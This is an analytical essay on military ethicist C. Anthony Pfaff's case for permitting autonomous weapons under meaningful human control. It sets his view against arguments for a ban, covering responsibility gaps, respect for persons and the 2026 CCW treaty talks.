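# C. Anthony Pfaff on autonomous weapons and meaningful human control

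## Pfaff's position between a ban and a defence of autonomous weapons

C. Anthony Pfaff is an American military ethicist and retired Army colonel who has written since 2019 about weapons that choose their own targets. He holds that armies may use such weapons if people keep enough control to answer for what the weapons do. This puts him between campaigners who want a treaty banning these weapons and writers who think armies may have a moral duty to build them.

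Pfaff came to the subject as a soldier trained in philosophy. According to the U.S. Army War College's *Dr. C. Anthony Pfaff*, he deployed to the 1991 Gulf War with the 82nd Airborne Division, taught philosophy at West Point, and then became a Middle East specialist, working as defence attaché in Kuwait and Baghdad and serving twice in the Iraq war. He advised the State Department from 2013 to 2016 and holds a doctorate in philosophy from Georgetown University. Patton (2021) reports in *Dr. Anthony Pfaff examined new territory in ethics* that Pfaff joined the War College, which educates the Army's senior officers, in 2016. He now directs its Strategic Research and Assessment Department and its press.

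Pfaff's essay *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons and Decision Support Systems* appeared in the online journal The Strategy Bridge in March 2019. The main statement of his view is *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies* (2020), in PRISM, a journal of the National Defense University. A companion article, *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies* (2020), extends the argument to drugs and implants for soldiers and to cyber operations. He, Christopher Lowrance and two others wrote *Trusting AI* (2023), on the expertise the Army needs to use artificial intelligence. In August 2026 he published a monograph, *Fighting with Data*, and a short commentary drawn from it, *From Reliability to Fit*, both about AI that advises commanders. Pfaff works for the Army, but his work carries notices that the views are his and not the government's.

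### Terms and positions

A lethal autonomous weapon system, or autonomous weapon, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once activated. Israel's Harpy, which circles over an area looking for enemy radars, works this way in at least one of its settings. A decision support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends options, such as targets or supply routes, for a person who then decides. Pfaff discusses the two together because both take over part of a decision about life and death.

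Pfaff judges autonomous weapons by the "war convention", the philosopher Michael Walzer's term for the shared moral and legal rules on war. These include professional codes, custom and international humanitarian law, which governs how armies may fight. They also include the just war tradition, which sets conditions for going to war (such as having a just cause and having tried other means) and for fighting justly (sparing noncombatants and keeping the harm in proportion to the military objective). A weapon is "evil in itself", or *mala in se*, if using it is wrong in any circumstances. Pfaff's PRISM article, which spells the phrase "mala en se", gives chemical and biological weapons as the standard cases.

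People who want a ban usually object to machines making the decision to kill. The philosopher Peter Asaro wrote in 2012 that "we cannot accept an automated system making the decision to take a human life". Leonard Kahn, who quotes the line in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, calls the view prohibitionism. Prohibitionists argue that using these weapons without meaningful human control violates human dignity, and is therefore immoral and should be illegal. People disagree about how much humans must know, decide and be able to stop for their control to be meaningful. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch helped to found, campaigns for a binding treaty. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed one that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects the user cannot predict, and restrict the rest by type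 of target, area, duration and human supervision. Robert Sparrow, the philosopher whose argument about respect for persons Pfaff takes most seriously, concludes in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that the case for calling the weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes maintained, but still strong enough to support a prohibition.

On the other side, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that machines could follow the rules of war better than soldiers do, because they often have a wider view of the battlefield and feel no fear, anger or wish for revenge that could lead to a war crime. Erich Riesen's argument in the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* starts from a principle that Bradley Strawser used in 2010 to defend remotely piloted drones: a state fighting a just war should not expose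 its soldiers to unnecessary lethal risk. Riesen adds psychological risk, such as post-traumatic stress, and moral risk, the burden of being to blame for a wrongful death. He thinks the state has strong reasons to use an autonomous weapon that spares soldiers these risks, even if it follows the laws of war only as well as the average human-controlled system.

Riesen also argues that using robots could protect the enemy. Losing a robot costs only money, so it can take the risk of holding its fire. Commanders could therefore demand more certainty before it attacks, or have it use nonlethal force where a frightened soldier would shoot. He concludes only that states should continue research and development, and that a ban now would throw away possible moral gains. David Deptula of the Mitchell Institute, an aerospace research centre, takes a firmer position in *An Operational Perspective on the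 Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*. He calls efforts to ban or overregulate the weapons counterproductive and expects well-designed ones to improve the ethical use of force.

Pfaff agrees with Arkin that machines may behave better than soldiers in some conditions. He doesn't think this settles the matter, since someone still has to answer for the errors the machines do make. In the PRISM article, he argues that using autonomous weapons is permissible where people can establish enough control to be responsible for the machine's behaviour. He concedes that such control usually means giving up some of what the technology can do.

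None of these writers is answering Pfaff. Asaro and Sparrow published before he did, and Riesen argues against Strawser, who accepts drones but rejects autonomous weapons. Their arguments that count against Pfaff below are objections to reasoning he shares with others.

### The argument against a ban

Pfaff sets pacifists aside because no argument about a particular weapon will persuade someone who rejects all military force. For everyone else, the question, in his view, is whether autonomous weapons are evil in themselves. If they are, he argues, the only morally appropriate thing for the United States to do is to refrain from developing them and work for an international ban. He admits that nobody really knows whether they are.

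Critics object that the weapons would sometimes leave no one responsible for a wrongful death, that killing by machine denies people respect, and that soldiers and politicians would grow careless. Pfaff accepts these as real moral concerns. But he thinks that the people who design, buy and command the weapons can reduce each of them, and that none therefore shows that every use is wrong. By 2019 he was already calling demands to eliminate or strictly reduce the weapons "off base".

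Even if Pfaff is right about the objections, a ban could still be justified, because states sometimes prohibit a weapon that has legitimate uses. The companion article gives an example. In the 1860s the Russian army acquired bullets that exploded on contact with soft surfaces, for blowing up ammunition wagons. Russia's war minister thought it improper to fire them at men, and in 1868 a conference in St Petersburg agreed to ban exploding projectiles under 400 grams. The states gave up a legitimate way of blowing up wagons because of what the bullets would do to soldiers. A campaigner can likewise argue that some uses of autonomous weapons may be harmless but that the likely pattern of use is bad enough to forbid them all. Pfaff therefore needs a positive reason against a ban, and he offers two.

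One of Pfaff's objections to a ban is that states have a duty to their soldiers. He starts with the legal scholar Geoffrey Corn, who argues that humanitarian limits are a noble goal but only one part of the war convention, which also allows states to defend themselves. Corn warns that if the law seems to forbid sensible tactics, soldiers will come to treat it as a fiction, or pretend to obey while looking for ways round it. Pfaff says his own concern goes deeper than evasion. Citing Walzer, he argues that a state must defend its citizens and give those who fight every advantage, at the least possible risk to them. He calls a ban "its own kind of moral failure" to the extent that it lowers their chances of success or raises their risk.

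Read literally, the duty to soldiers would excuse nearly anything. Nerve gas might also save the lives of the soldiers who used it. Classing gas as evil in itself doesn't resolve the problem, because in the PRISM article Pfaff uses the duty as a reason not to put autonomous weapons in that class. If the duty can keep one effective weapon out of the class, it is hard to see why it wouldn't do the same for another. The duty to soldiers is also not the only consideration. Walzer holds that officers owe care to civilians on every side as well as to their own troops. And Strawser, who based his defence of drones on the duty to spare soldiers risk, thought the objections to autonomous weapons strong enough to override it.

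The companion article handles this much better. Pfaff says there that if military usefulness were the only standard, even weapons of mass destruction would pass. He asks instead whether a technology respects moral norms, whether it is necessary, and whether its harms are out of proportion to the good it does. He counts a technology as necessary only if it prevents a disadvantage that an adversary could exploit, so an advantage alone is not enough. If a less efficient option would do the job without breaking a norm, the state should take it. His example is amphetamines for tired pilots. If the air force could fly the same number of missions by training more crews or moving its bases closer, drugging the pilots would not be necessary, even if it were cheaper.

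On this version, the duty to soldiers clearly does not excuse every effective weapon, which is a point in Pfaff's favour. But this version also concedes a lot, because a state can no longer justify an autonomous weapon just by pointing out that it would make wars safer or cheaper to fight. The state has to show what it would suffer without the weapon, and that depends on what its rivals have.

Pfaff's other reason is competition from rivals. He notes that China has vowed to lead the world in AI by 2030 and will use that lead for military purposes, so the Pentagon has "little choice" but to proceed. He argues that a government that leaves its citizens exposed has also failed them, but he does not claim that a rival's wrongdoing justifies one's own.

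This is a strong argument against giving up the weapons unilaterally, but a very weak one against a treaty that rivals join and keep. If both sides go without, neither suffers the disadvantage that Pfaff's necessity test requires, and the duty to soldiers may even favour the treaty, since it would protect them from enemy autonomous weapons. It is still reasonable to doubt that rivals would comply, because the software that lets a drone attack on its own is much harder for an inspector to find than a missile silo.

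Pfaff's historical cases give mixed evidence on whether states will respect limits on weapons. Britain and the United States backed rules in the 1930s that required submarines to ensure the safety of merchant crews before sinking their ships, but Germany and the United States both waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Second World War. The ban on chemical weapons held in Europe during that war, then failed in the Iran-Iraq War. No state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, and Pfaff infers from this that even very self-interested governments can hold back if the consequences are severe enough. The cases suggest that a treaty on autonomous weapons would need the main military powers to join and have some reason to stay, but they don't show that it would fail.

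### Whether safer wars are easier to start

Pfaff's other large worry is that autonomous weapons may create a moral hazard for politicians, by which he means a temptation to take more risk because someone else will bear the consequences. A government that can fight without losing its own soldiers may use force sooner. He quotes Christian Enemark, who wrote in a 2014 book on armed drones that leaders with fewer deaths and grieving families to contemplate "might accordingly feel less anxious about using force".

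Pfaff replies in the PRISM article that although American drone strikes multiplied in the decade before he wrote, he sees no matching rise in escalation to wider wars. In Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, the conflicts came before the drones. He also argues that how easy a leader finds it to use force is a psychological question, while whether the force is just is a moral one, so answering one does not answer the other. He proposes asking what the United States would and should do without the technology. If it should use force anyway, a more precise weapon makes that force more humane. If it should not, force is probably wrong with any weapon.

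This works for judging a single strike. It works less well for deciding which weapons to build or permit, because the number of unjust strikes matters there, and making strikes easier can raise that number. Critics predicted that drones would lead to more frequent use of force, and Pfaff grants that strikes expanded. He is stricter in the companion article, where he writes that any technology that makes war more likely will be "problematic, if not prohibited", and that low risk can tempt leaders to skip costlier but peaceful alternatives. Riesen answers the same objection by pointing out that it applies to every technology that makes fighting safer, including the drones that Strawser accepts. He adds that the size of the effect is an empirical matter, and that critics have not shown that autonomous weapons differ from earlier technologies in this respect. He is right that this evidence is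 missing, but the objection may still be sound even though it also applies to drones.

Pfaff also wants strict oversight of decisions to use low-risk weapons, and more openness than the American drone programme has shown. He worries that the United States could be drawn into other people's wars, since militants with local grievances often cooperate with networks that threaten it. When pressure grows to strike these militants as well, he would require a demonstrable link between the target and a threat to the United States.

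He would have states turn some of this into rules:

- The United States should work with other states that develop AI to update international law, so that it sets out who is responsible when people use semi-autonomous and fully autonomous systems.
- States should agree to use the weapons only under the conditions of *jus ad vim*, a set of just-war standards for force short of war. These allow an armed response to smaller acts of aggression, but require steps to avoid escalation and a high probability that the force will achieve its aim.
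- Exporting states should require buyers to use the weapons only in just wars and by just means, with a strong presumption of refusal for buyers who have a poor record.

The export rule Pfaff proposed was stricter than American practice at the time. The United States had loosened its policy on drone sales in 2018, and Pfaff notes that the new policy dropped the "strong presumption of denial" for the larger, longer-range systems.

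These proposals are in tension with his argument about rivals. If China and Russia cannot be trusted to keep a ban, it is not obvious why they would keep a promise to use autonomous weapons only in response to aggression. Pfaff's best answer is probably that states give up less by accepting limits than by forgoing the weapons, so more states would accept limits and fewer would cheat. That is plausible, but the same reasoning is behind the part of the Red Cross proposal that would set conditions on use, much like his. His disagreement with the Red Cross is over the prohibitions it proposes, above all the one on weapons that target people.

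### The rules in December 2026

States negotiate on autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that limits particular kinds of arms through separate protocols. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol. The United Nations General Assembly, which votes by majority, passed its first resolution on the subject in December 2023, but such resolutions are not binding.

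Supporters of a treaty had hoped for a breakthrough at the convention's review conference in Geneva, from 16 to 20 November 2026. According to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, seven countries wanted twenty-five days of negotiation and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the committee, suggested fifteen days in each of 2027 and 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution at the UN, which Løvold took as a sign of broad support for international controls. Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

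Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, says that the attempt to agree a mandate for a binding treaty failed just before five in the morning on 21 November, after an all-night session. The conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. An expert group will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the text should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese report.

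Russia's opposition to binding rules helps Pfaff's case. A treaty negotiated elsewhere by willing states would not bind Russia, the rival whose weapons most worry European armies, and he could fairly say that signing it would leave a disadvantage in place. American opposition helps him less. Bot Mutiny reported before the conference that the United States, like Russia, was seeking to block binding rules. A government can't rely much on the absence of a treaty as an argument when it is helping to prevent one, and Pfaff himself advised Washington to work with other powers to update the law.

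American policy looks much like Pfaff's conditional permission. *Controlling Command* (Giordano and Annett, 2026) names Directive 3000.09 of the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, as current policy in April 2026. The department issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in 2023. It does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review certain systems before development and again before fielding. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, and the department can rewrite it without other states' consent.

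## Whether autonomous weapons leave no one responsible

A responsibility gap exists when a machine causes wrongful harm and it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. Andreas Matthias used the term for learning machines in 2004, and the gap has since become one of the main arguments for banning autonomous weapons. Pfaff approaches the problem through ordinary weapons, which also go wrong. When a shell lands on the wrong house, the fault may lie with an operator who misused the gun, a manufacturer who built it badly or a developer who designed it badly. Investigators may never find out which, but some person could be held responsible.

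Pfaff thinks AI makes this harder because the machine takes over part of the decision, and the people around it may be unable to tell why it decided as it did. His example is three remotely controlled armed robots that reached Iraq in 2007. Troops reportedly never used them because their guns moved when they should not have. This is a poor example, since a gun that moves by itself sounds like an ordinary malfunction. His argument is better when he cites Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz's point that a neural network stores much of what it has learned in the strengths of its connections, not in code an engineer could read. Designers also can't foresee every situation a complex system will meet. So a weapon may kill someone it should not, even if it works exactly as its makers intended and everyone involved has done their job properly.

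Oimann's (2023) survey of the debate, *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, separates easy cases from hard ones. If a programmer sets a weapon to hunt civilians, the case is easy, because he has used it as a tool for a crime. A case is hard when no one meant any harm and no one was careless. Only hard cases can leave a responsibility gap, so the seriousness of the problem depends largely on how common they would be.

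### Why the machine cannot take the blame

Pfaff rejects the idea that the machine might be at fault when no person is. He starts from Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's account of a moral agent as something that can notice when it may cause harm or neglect a duty, and adjust what it does. To build such an agent, engineers could try to write a rule for every situation, which is realistic only for very narrow jobs, or they could build a machine that learns to judge for itself. A machine that learns would have to work out what people intend and know which facts about a scene are relevant to their intentions.

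Pfaff borrows an example from Marcello Guarini and Paul Bello. Soldiers looking for an insurgent burst into a room and see several young children running at them with knives. If the village is Sikh, the soldiers may know that Sikhs often wear a dagger as a symbol rather than a weapon. They may also see from the way the children run that they are playing. Pfaff thinks it would be daunting, perhaps impossible, to program a robot to make these judgments. One reason he gives is the frame problem. Any new fact can change what other facts mean, and a computer, as he describes it, has to search everything it has stored to find out which ones.

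This part of the argument is outdated because it describes programs that reason over a stored list of facts. Neural networks don't work that way, and current general-purpose models can usually explain why a Sikh child might be carrying a dagger. It is much less certain that a small computer on a drone could get this right within a second, through dust, but that is an engineering question whose answer may change from year to year.

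Pfaff's other argument applies even if the machine does its job well. In a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room, receives Chinese characters, looks up the right reply in a rule book and passes it out. With a good enough book, he would seem fluent without understanding any Chinese. Pfaff infers that the man neither intends nor cares about what his replies mean. A weapon could likewise give the right answer about the children without caring whether they live.

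Philosophers still dispute Searle's conclusion. A common reply is that the whole system of man, book and room understands Chinese, even if the man does not. But Pfaff needs only the weaker claim that no one knows how to blame or punish a weapon in a way that means something to it, as we expect blame and punishment to do when we hold people responsible. A more capable weapon should make fewer mistakes, perhaps so few that the gap in responsibility hardly matters in practice, but it would be no more responsible for the mistakes it still made.

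### The case for a ban

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft run by an advanced AI that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. Nothing has malfunctioned. The aircraft may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers blaming the programmer, the commander who sent the aircraft and the machine itself, but rejects all three. He argues that the more the machine decides for itself, the less fair it is to blame anyone else, and he doesn't see how anyone could hold the machine responsible.

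Sparrow argues that this matters because a just war requires that someone can answer for each death. In his view, killing people when no one can answer for it treats them "like vermin", and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why they were killed. There must also be someone to whom the rule against attacking civilians applies. Sparrow allows for accidents, but he objects to weapons for which it is "typically impossible" to hold anyone responsible for the casualties. He thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

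Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than campaigners might like. He says that a missile that steers itself or pursues its target to a limited extent raises no new ethical question. He is worried about machines that act on something like their own reasons and revise those reasons from experience, which the radar-hunting Harpy does not come close to doing.

The legal scholar Hin-Yan Liu argues for a ban without assuming such a clever machine. International law makes it a crime to bring children onto the battlefield, regardless of how they behave there. According to Pfaff's summary, Liu argues that recruiting children is criminal both because it wrongs them and because it introduces fighters who cannot be responsible for what they do. Liu holds that autonomous weapons are irresponsible in the same sense, and concludes that states should ban them and punish those who deploy them.

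The comparison with child soldiers is clever but probably can't support a ban. Surely the main reason to keep children out of war is the harm it does to them, and sending a drone to fight doesn't wrong the drone. Armies also use dogs, which are no more responsible for their actions than children are, and hardly anyone considers that a crime. And if a court can punish a commander for deploying an autonomous weapon, then someone can be held responsible, at least for the deployment.

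Pfaff accepts that autonomous weapons could damage the rules of war. He argues that norms disappear when people stop holding one another to them. If workers arrive late and no one objects, others follow, and eventually there is no rule about arriving on time. Because some harms done by autonomous weapons would be no one's fault, commanders would have a reason to use the machines more often, and to blame them even when a person was at fault. After enough such cases, the authorities might rarely apply the rules to anyone. Pfaff therefore grants that it is not enough for a weapon to be accurate and spare civilians if using it undermines the rules. He offers no evidence for this prediction beyond the workplace analogy, but it is plausible, because harms that are no one's fault would only have to be common enough to serve as an excuse.

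### Spreading responsibility

Pfaff replies that people who do wrong with ordinary weapons often escape responsibility too. He sees no clear moral difference between failing to hold someone responsible and having no one to hold responsible, since both seem equally destructive to norms. A later case supports his first point. On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed the aid worker Zemari Ahmadi and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon first said the strike had been necessary, then called it a tragic mistake, and punished no one, as the philosopher Chomanski (2023) recounts in *A Moral Bind?*.

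Armies already let wrongdoers go unpunished, but that does not make it harmless to add cases in which no one is to blame. Pfaff concedes that the two problems have different remedies. A state can remove whatever protects wrongdoers, but when there is no wrongdoer, the way forward "is not so clear".

Pfaff proposes giving people duties at every stage. Acquisition officials, designers, programmers and manufacturers would have to do their work with the war convention in mind, as commanders and operators must. States would set standards for holding them responsible when a machine breaks the rules. Pfaff compares this to fitting a safety device to a rifle. Operators would have to justify their trust in any fact or judgment the machine gave them, and might be responsible for a violation if they could not. They could use the machine only in the conditions it was designed for, and would have to stop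 it if those conditions changed.

In the 2023 monograph, Pfaff and colleagues also draw on the doctrine of command responsibility. Criminal law usually requires that a person did the act and intended to break the law, but a commander is also responsible for crimes he should have known about and could have prevented. The Nuremberg trials established that a commander can't ordinarily deny knowledge of reports that reached his headquarters, and that failing to obtain full information is itself a dereliction of duty. Under this doctrine, a commander who uses AI is responsible for making sure that the data suit the place where his troops are fighting, and for how much risk of error he accepts.

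The doctrine of command responsibility doesn't apply neatly to autonomous weapons. It holds commanders responsible for their subordinates' crimes, and a machine can't commit a crime because it can't intend anything. Pfaff and colleagues extend the commander's duty to preventing unintended harm. This is sensible, but it means the commander answers for his own carelessness, which is more likely to lead to a reprimand than a war crimes trial.

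### An invented strike

Suppose an army launches a drone that can find and destroy tanks in an area ten kilometres square without human approval for each attack. The drone hits a school bus and kills the children on board. Under Pfaff's scheme, who is responsible depends on what went wrong.

If the manufacturer trained the software on thousands of pictures of tanks and lorries but hardly any of buses, the designers are responsible for the data, and so are the acquisition officials who bought the drone without checking. The commander is also responsible if a test report showing that the software misidentified buses had reached his headquarters, even if he never read it. He is probably not responsible if the manufacturer hid the result.

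In another case, the data were good, but the army had tested the drone only in the desert and the commander sent it out over snow. Pfaff and colleagues warn that software trained on tanks in the desert will probably misjudge a tank partly covered in snow. If the designers stated this limit, they did their job. The commander is responsible for sending the drone, and the operator for trusting it. If the snow began after the launch, the operator is responsible only if he could have noticed it and called the drone back.

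Now suppose that the data were good, the tests covered snow and there was no reason to expect a bus. The driver had taken a detour with a pipe tied to the roof, and in low sun the software misidentified the pipe as a gun. No reasonable test would have included this combination. Nobody on Pfaff's list has neglected a duty, so nobody is responsible for the harm to the children.

Pfaff accepts that such errors will remain. He claims only that it is possible to "reduce, if not close" the gap, and he does not think the part that stays open justifies a ban, given the state's duty to its soldiers. Pfaff and colleagues add that if a system targets as well as people do or better, there are good ethical reasons to use it even though it sometimes harms civilians. They also reject making commanders answer for every harm, because commanders would then avoid the systems. That could lead to deaths among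 their own soldiers, and the software would not get the corrections that come with use.

Sparrow's allowance for accidents supports Pfaff's argument here. If errors like the one with the pipe cause only a small share of the wrongful deaths, responsibility is not typically impossible. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller go further in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, which defends the weapons on the same just-war assumptions as Sparrow. Oimann explains their comparison with a bridge, which engineers must build to an agreed standard of safety. If a once-in-a-century storm brings the bridge down, and the standard did not require it to survive such a storm, there may be no one responsible for the deaths.

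But engineers have long records of storms, while an army knows much less about how new software will behave in a new war against an enemy trying to fool it. The people who cross a bridge also benefit from it, which may not be true of the families whose children were on the bus.

### Whether anyone would answer

Oimann distinguishes the responsibility gap from the problem of many hands, the worry that when dozens of people are involved in a weapon, each will blame another. She argues that there is no fixed amount of responsibility to share out, so a careless programmer is no less responsible because a procurement officer was careless too. If she is right, Pfaff's scheme need not dilute anyone's responsibility. But it also doesn't help with the case of the pipe on the roof, because adding people who did their jobs properly adds no one who is at fault. Oimann also rejects the claim that the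 gap disappears because someone in the chain is always to blame. A developer may be responsible for a weapon's design without being responsible for what the weapon did in use.

Filler is more confident in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a 2026 chapter for an American defence institute. He argues that any gap in responsibility results from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice", and that distributing responsibility makes it clearer. In his view, developers answer for foreseeable flaws, operators for their judgment on the spot, commanders for authorising the weapon and states for the rules. He compares a commander to a ship's captain who loses her command over a collision that happened while she was asleep, but in that example someone was negligent. Filler also says commanders may not use a system they cannot reliably understand in a given setting, so he closes the gap largely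 by forbidding the unpredictable weapons that would open it. He warns that AI breaks a lethal decision into small technical steps, so that each person involved feels like a technician and not like someone who helped to kill, which written duties alone won't prevent.

The philosopher Miller (2025) gives a better answer to the case of the pipe on the roof in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*. Although no one could foresee that error, everyone knew that the weapon might do something unforeseen. He argues that politicians and commanders who deploy such a weapon anyway are morally responsible for unjust harm that results, jointly with the designers, manufacturers and operators who also knew. People are therefore morally responsible for the harm even if the law holds no one responsible.

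This seems right, and it would give the children's families much of what Sparrow demands, namely the names of those responsible and their reasons. But if the risk was reasonable, those who took it owe an explanation and perhaps compensation, and they do not deserve punishment. Miller does not endorse the weapons Pfaff would permit. He assumes that lethal weapons are unacceptable when no human can step in, and the uses he defends in detail leave someone able to override the machine.

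Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard propose, as Chomanski describes it, that the individuals who design, develop or deploy a weapon knowingly agree in advance to answer for whatever it does, including things no one intended or could predict. They call this a "moral gambit" and would support it with audits and procedures for redress. The agreement would make clear from the start who had taken the risk. But they would allow the gambit only for non-lethal uses, so it can't justify the weapons in dispute here.

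Chomanski doubts that armies would carry out even this much. Besides the Kabul strike, he cites a 2014 Amnesty International report, which found that American commanders could veto prosecutions of their own troops and that soldiers had little reason to report one another. He also fears that enforcement, if it did work, would make officers too cautious. The US Food and Drug Administration gets the blame when it approves a harmful drug, but not when people die waiting for a good one. A supervisor there once agreed that the evidence for a new form of insulin was compelling, but refused to approve it after only four months because of how that would look if anything went wrong. For the same reason, officers might hold back a weapon that would have saved lives. Pfaff and his colleagues share this fear about a standard that is too strict.

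Weak enforcement is the more serious problem for Pfaff. His scheme relies on the institutions that punished no one over Kabul, and would require them to pursue officials and contractors as well as soldiers. If people often escape responsibility for ordinary weapons, as he says, there is less reason to expect that anyone would answer for the bus, even if the training data were plainly bad. To make his scheme work, a state would need to record who accepted which risk before each deployment, as Filler recommends. It would also need prosecutors who do not report to the commanders they might have to charge.

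## Whether machine killing denies respect and weakens the warrior ethos

Sparrow thinks killing by autonomous weapons could wrong the dead, including enemy soldiers whom the army was entitled to attack, even if the state always found someone to answer for the deaths. His objection must be about something other than accuracy, because in *Robots and Respect* he concedes that machines might one day tell military from civilian targets better than people do in anti-submarine warfare, air combat or attacks on tanks in a confined area.

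Sparrow bases his argument on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued in 1972 that the rules of war rest on respect for persons, Kant's idea that we owe reasons to each person and may never treat anyone merely as a means. For Nagel, whatever we intentionally do to someone must be aimed at him "as a subject". A soldier who shoots an enemy can meet this standard if he recognises a person and has a reason that applies to that person, such as that the man is fighting. He must also accept that the man might have had a right not to be attacked, as a civilian would. Sparrow argues that when a machine picks the target, in a sense no one decides whether that person should live or die.

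Sparrow then points out a weakness in this argument, which is that it treats the robot as the killer, although many autonomous weapons will be only tools of the officer who launches them. That officer doesn't know who will die, but neither does one who lays a landmine or fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. If those weapons are compatible with respect, an autonomous one may be too.

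Sparrow's fallback argument is that respect depends partly on convention. Societies differ over what counts as desecrating a corpse, and the corpse feels nothing, yet mutilating it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses. Sparrow thinks that sending a robot to kill someone also expresses contempt, and he cites a survey that found high levels of public hostility to killer robots. This is a much weaker argument, since people may dislike these weapons because they expect them to malfunction. Their attitudes may also change. In Ethics & International Affairs' *Interview with Robert Sparrow on Autonomous Weapon Systems and Respect in Warfare* (2016), he grants that people may stop seeing such killing as disrespectful, and he wants to entrench the present attitude before they do. That is a coherent political aim, but it's hard to see how a weapon can be evil in itself if it would become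 acceptable once people got used to it.

Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves, in a 2016 reply also called *Robots and Respect*, argue that the difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory. They add that if an army may send soldiers but expects machines to kill fewer civilians, sending the machines is consistent with respect. Pfaff reaches nearly the same conclusion through a different argument.

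Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect Revisited*, has since widened the subject from autonomous weapon systems to autonomous military operations. The essay is probably part of a series in which Ethics & International Affairs (2026) asked some of its most cited authors to revisit their earlier work. Preserving respect by keeping a person at the trigger is harder when whole operations are autonomous, because a soldier could fire every shot himself and still decide little if software chose the objective, the route and the timing.

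### The machine judge

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military technology, calls the dignity objection to autonomous weapons an "unusual, almost bizarre critique" in his 2018 book *Army of None*. He argues that no tradition of war has ever given enemies a right to a dignified death. Pfaff agrees that death by robot is no more horrible than other deaths in war, but says that Scharre's argument "misses the point". Pfaff is concerned with how someone reached the decision to kill.

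Pfaff compares an autonomous weapon to a machine that judges people who break the law, and he thinks there is something wrong with such a machine's judgment even when it is correct. The machine could conceivably take in more data than any human judge, but it could not put itself in the defendant's place and ask whether it would have done the same. A human judge who does this may find a reason for leniency that no one had thought of before the hearing. Pfaff thinks that mercy depends on this freedom to discover what is relevant during the case. He notes that European Union law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, and that American states which allow computer-generated decisions typically provide an appeal to a human.

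Unlike a target on a battlefield, a defendant at trial gets to speak. Pfaff addresses this difference in a note, saying he doesn't expect soldiers to negotiate with their targets. He asks only that the decision to harm a person be made by another person, who understands this and considers reasons not to do it. While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw a half-dressed enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't shoot, partly because the man was holding up his trousers. The rules of war would have allowed him to shoot, and no one would have thought to list that as a reason for holding fire.

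In the same note, Pfaff says that autonomous systems may learn to recognise many relevant facts but would still consider only reasons to harm, not reasons to refrain. This is overstated, because engineers can make software treat a white flag or a nearby school as a reason to hold fire, and current general-purpose models can raise considerations that nobody listed for them. His claim is more defensible if he means that a machine doesn't care about the person in front of it, so nothing moves it to spare someone it is permitted to kill. Even then, the freedom that allowed Orwell to spare a man also allows a soldier to kill out of revenge, which is why Arkin would rather trust machines.

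Pfaff follows Sparrow in saying that not all uses of autonomous systems break the relationship between the killer and the killed. The relationship remains when a person makes the decision or acts on the advice of a decision support system. In the 2019 version of the argument in The Strategy Bridge, "all" uses break it, but the next sentence contradicts this, so the word "not" is probably missing.

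Pfaff also thinks the relationship matters less for combatants. An Islamic State fighter would not know whether a human or a machine process had led to the bomb that hit him, so Pfaff infers that the difference doesn't seem to matter much. This is a bad argument by his own standards. A page earlier he says that respect does not require the target to know that anyone is acting on him, and Sparrow's example of the corpse shows why. If respect depends on the killer's reasons, the target's ignorance can't make it unimportant.

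Pfaff accepts that a problem remains for civilians. He borrows a test from the legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, who argue that a state should not use a weapon abroad that it would refuse to use at home. But a state under invasion might well choose to use autonomous weapons at home if they killed fewer of its citizens. Pfaff adds that equal treatment is not enough, because states often use their own citizens as mere means. He therefore needs a standard of respect that doesn't depend on how a state treats its own people.

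### Respect through lower risk

Pfaff takes that standard from the political theorist Arthur Applbaum. Applbaum argues that if a general rule sometimes helps a person and never disadvantages him, people who follow it can be understood as acting for his sake. Applying this to targeting, Pfaff reasons that if machines are more precise than soldiers and never kill from rage or fatigue, using them puts nobody at greater risk. States are then at least permitted to use them, and perhaps obliged to. In his view, doing so counts as respect even if the machine breaks the relationship that Sparrow describes.

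The companion article, *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies*, illustrates the principle with a thought experiment by Bernard Williams. An army officer is about to shoot twenty prisoners. He tells a visitor named Jim that if Jim shoots one of them, the other nineteen will live, but if Jim refuses, all twenty will die. If Jim draws lots to decide whom to shoot, each prisoner's chance of dying falls from certainty to one in twenty, so each can see that Jim is acting for his sake, though one of them will die.

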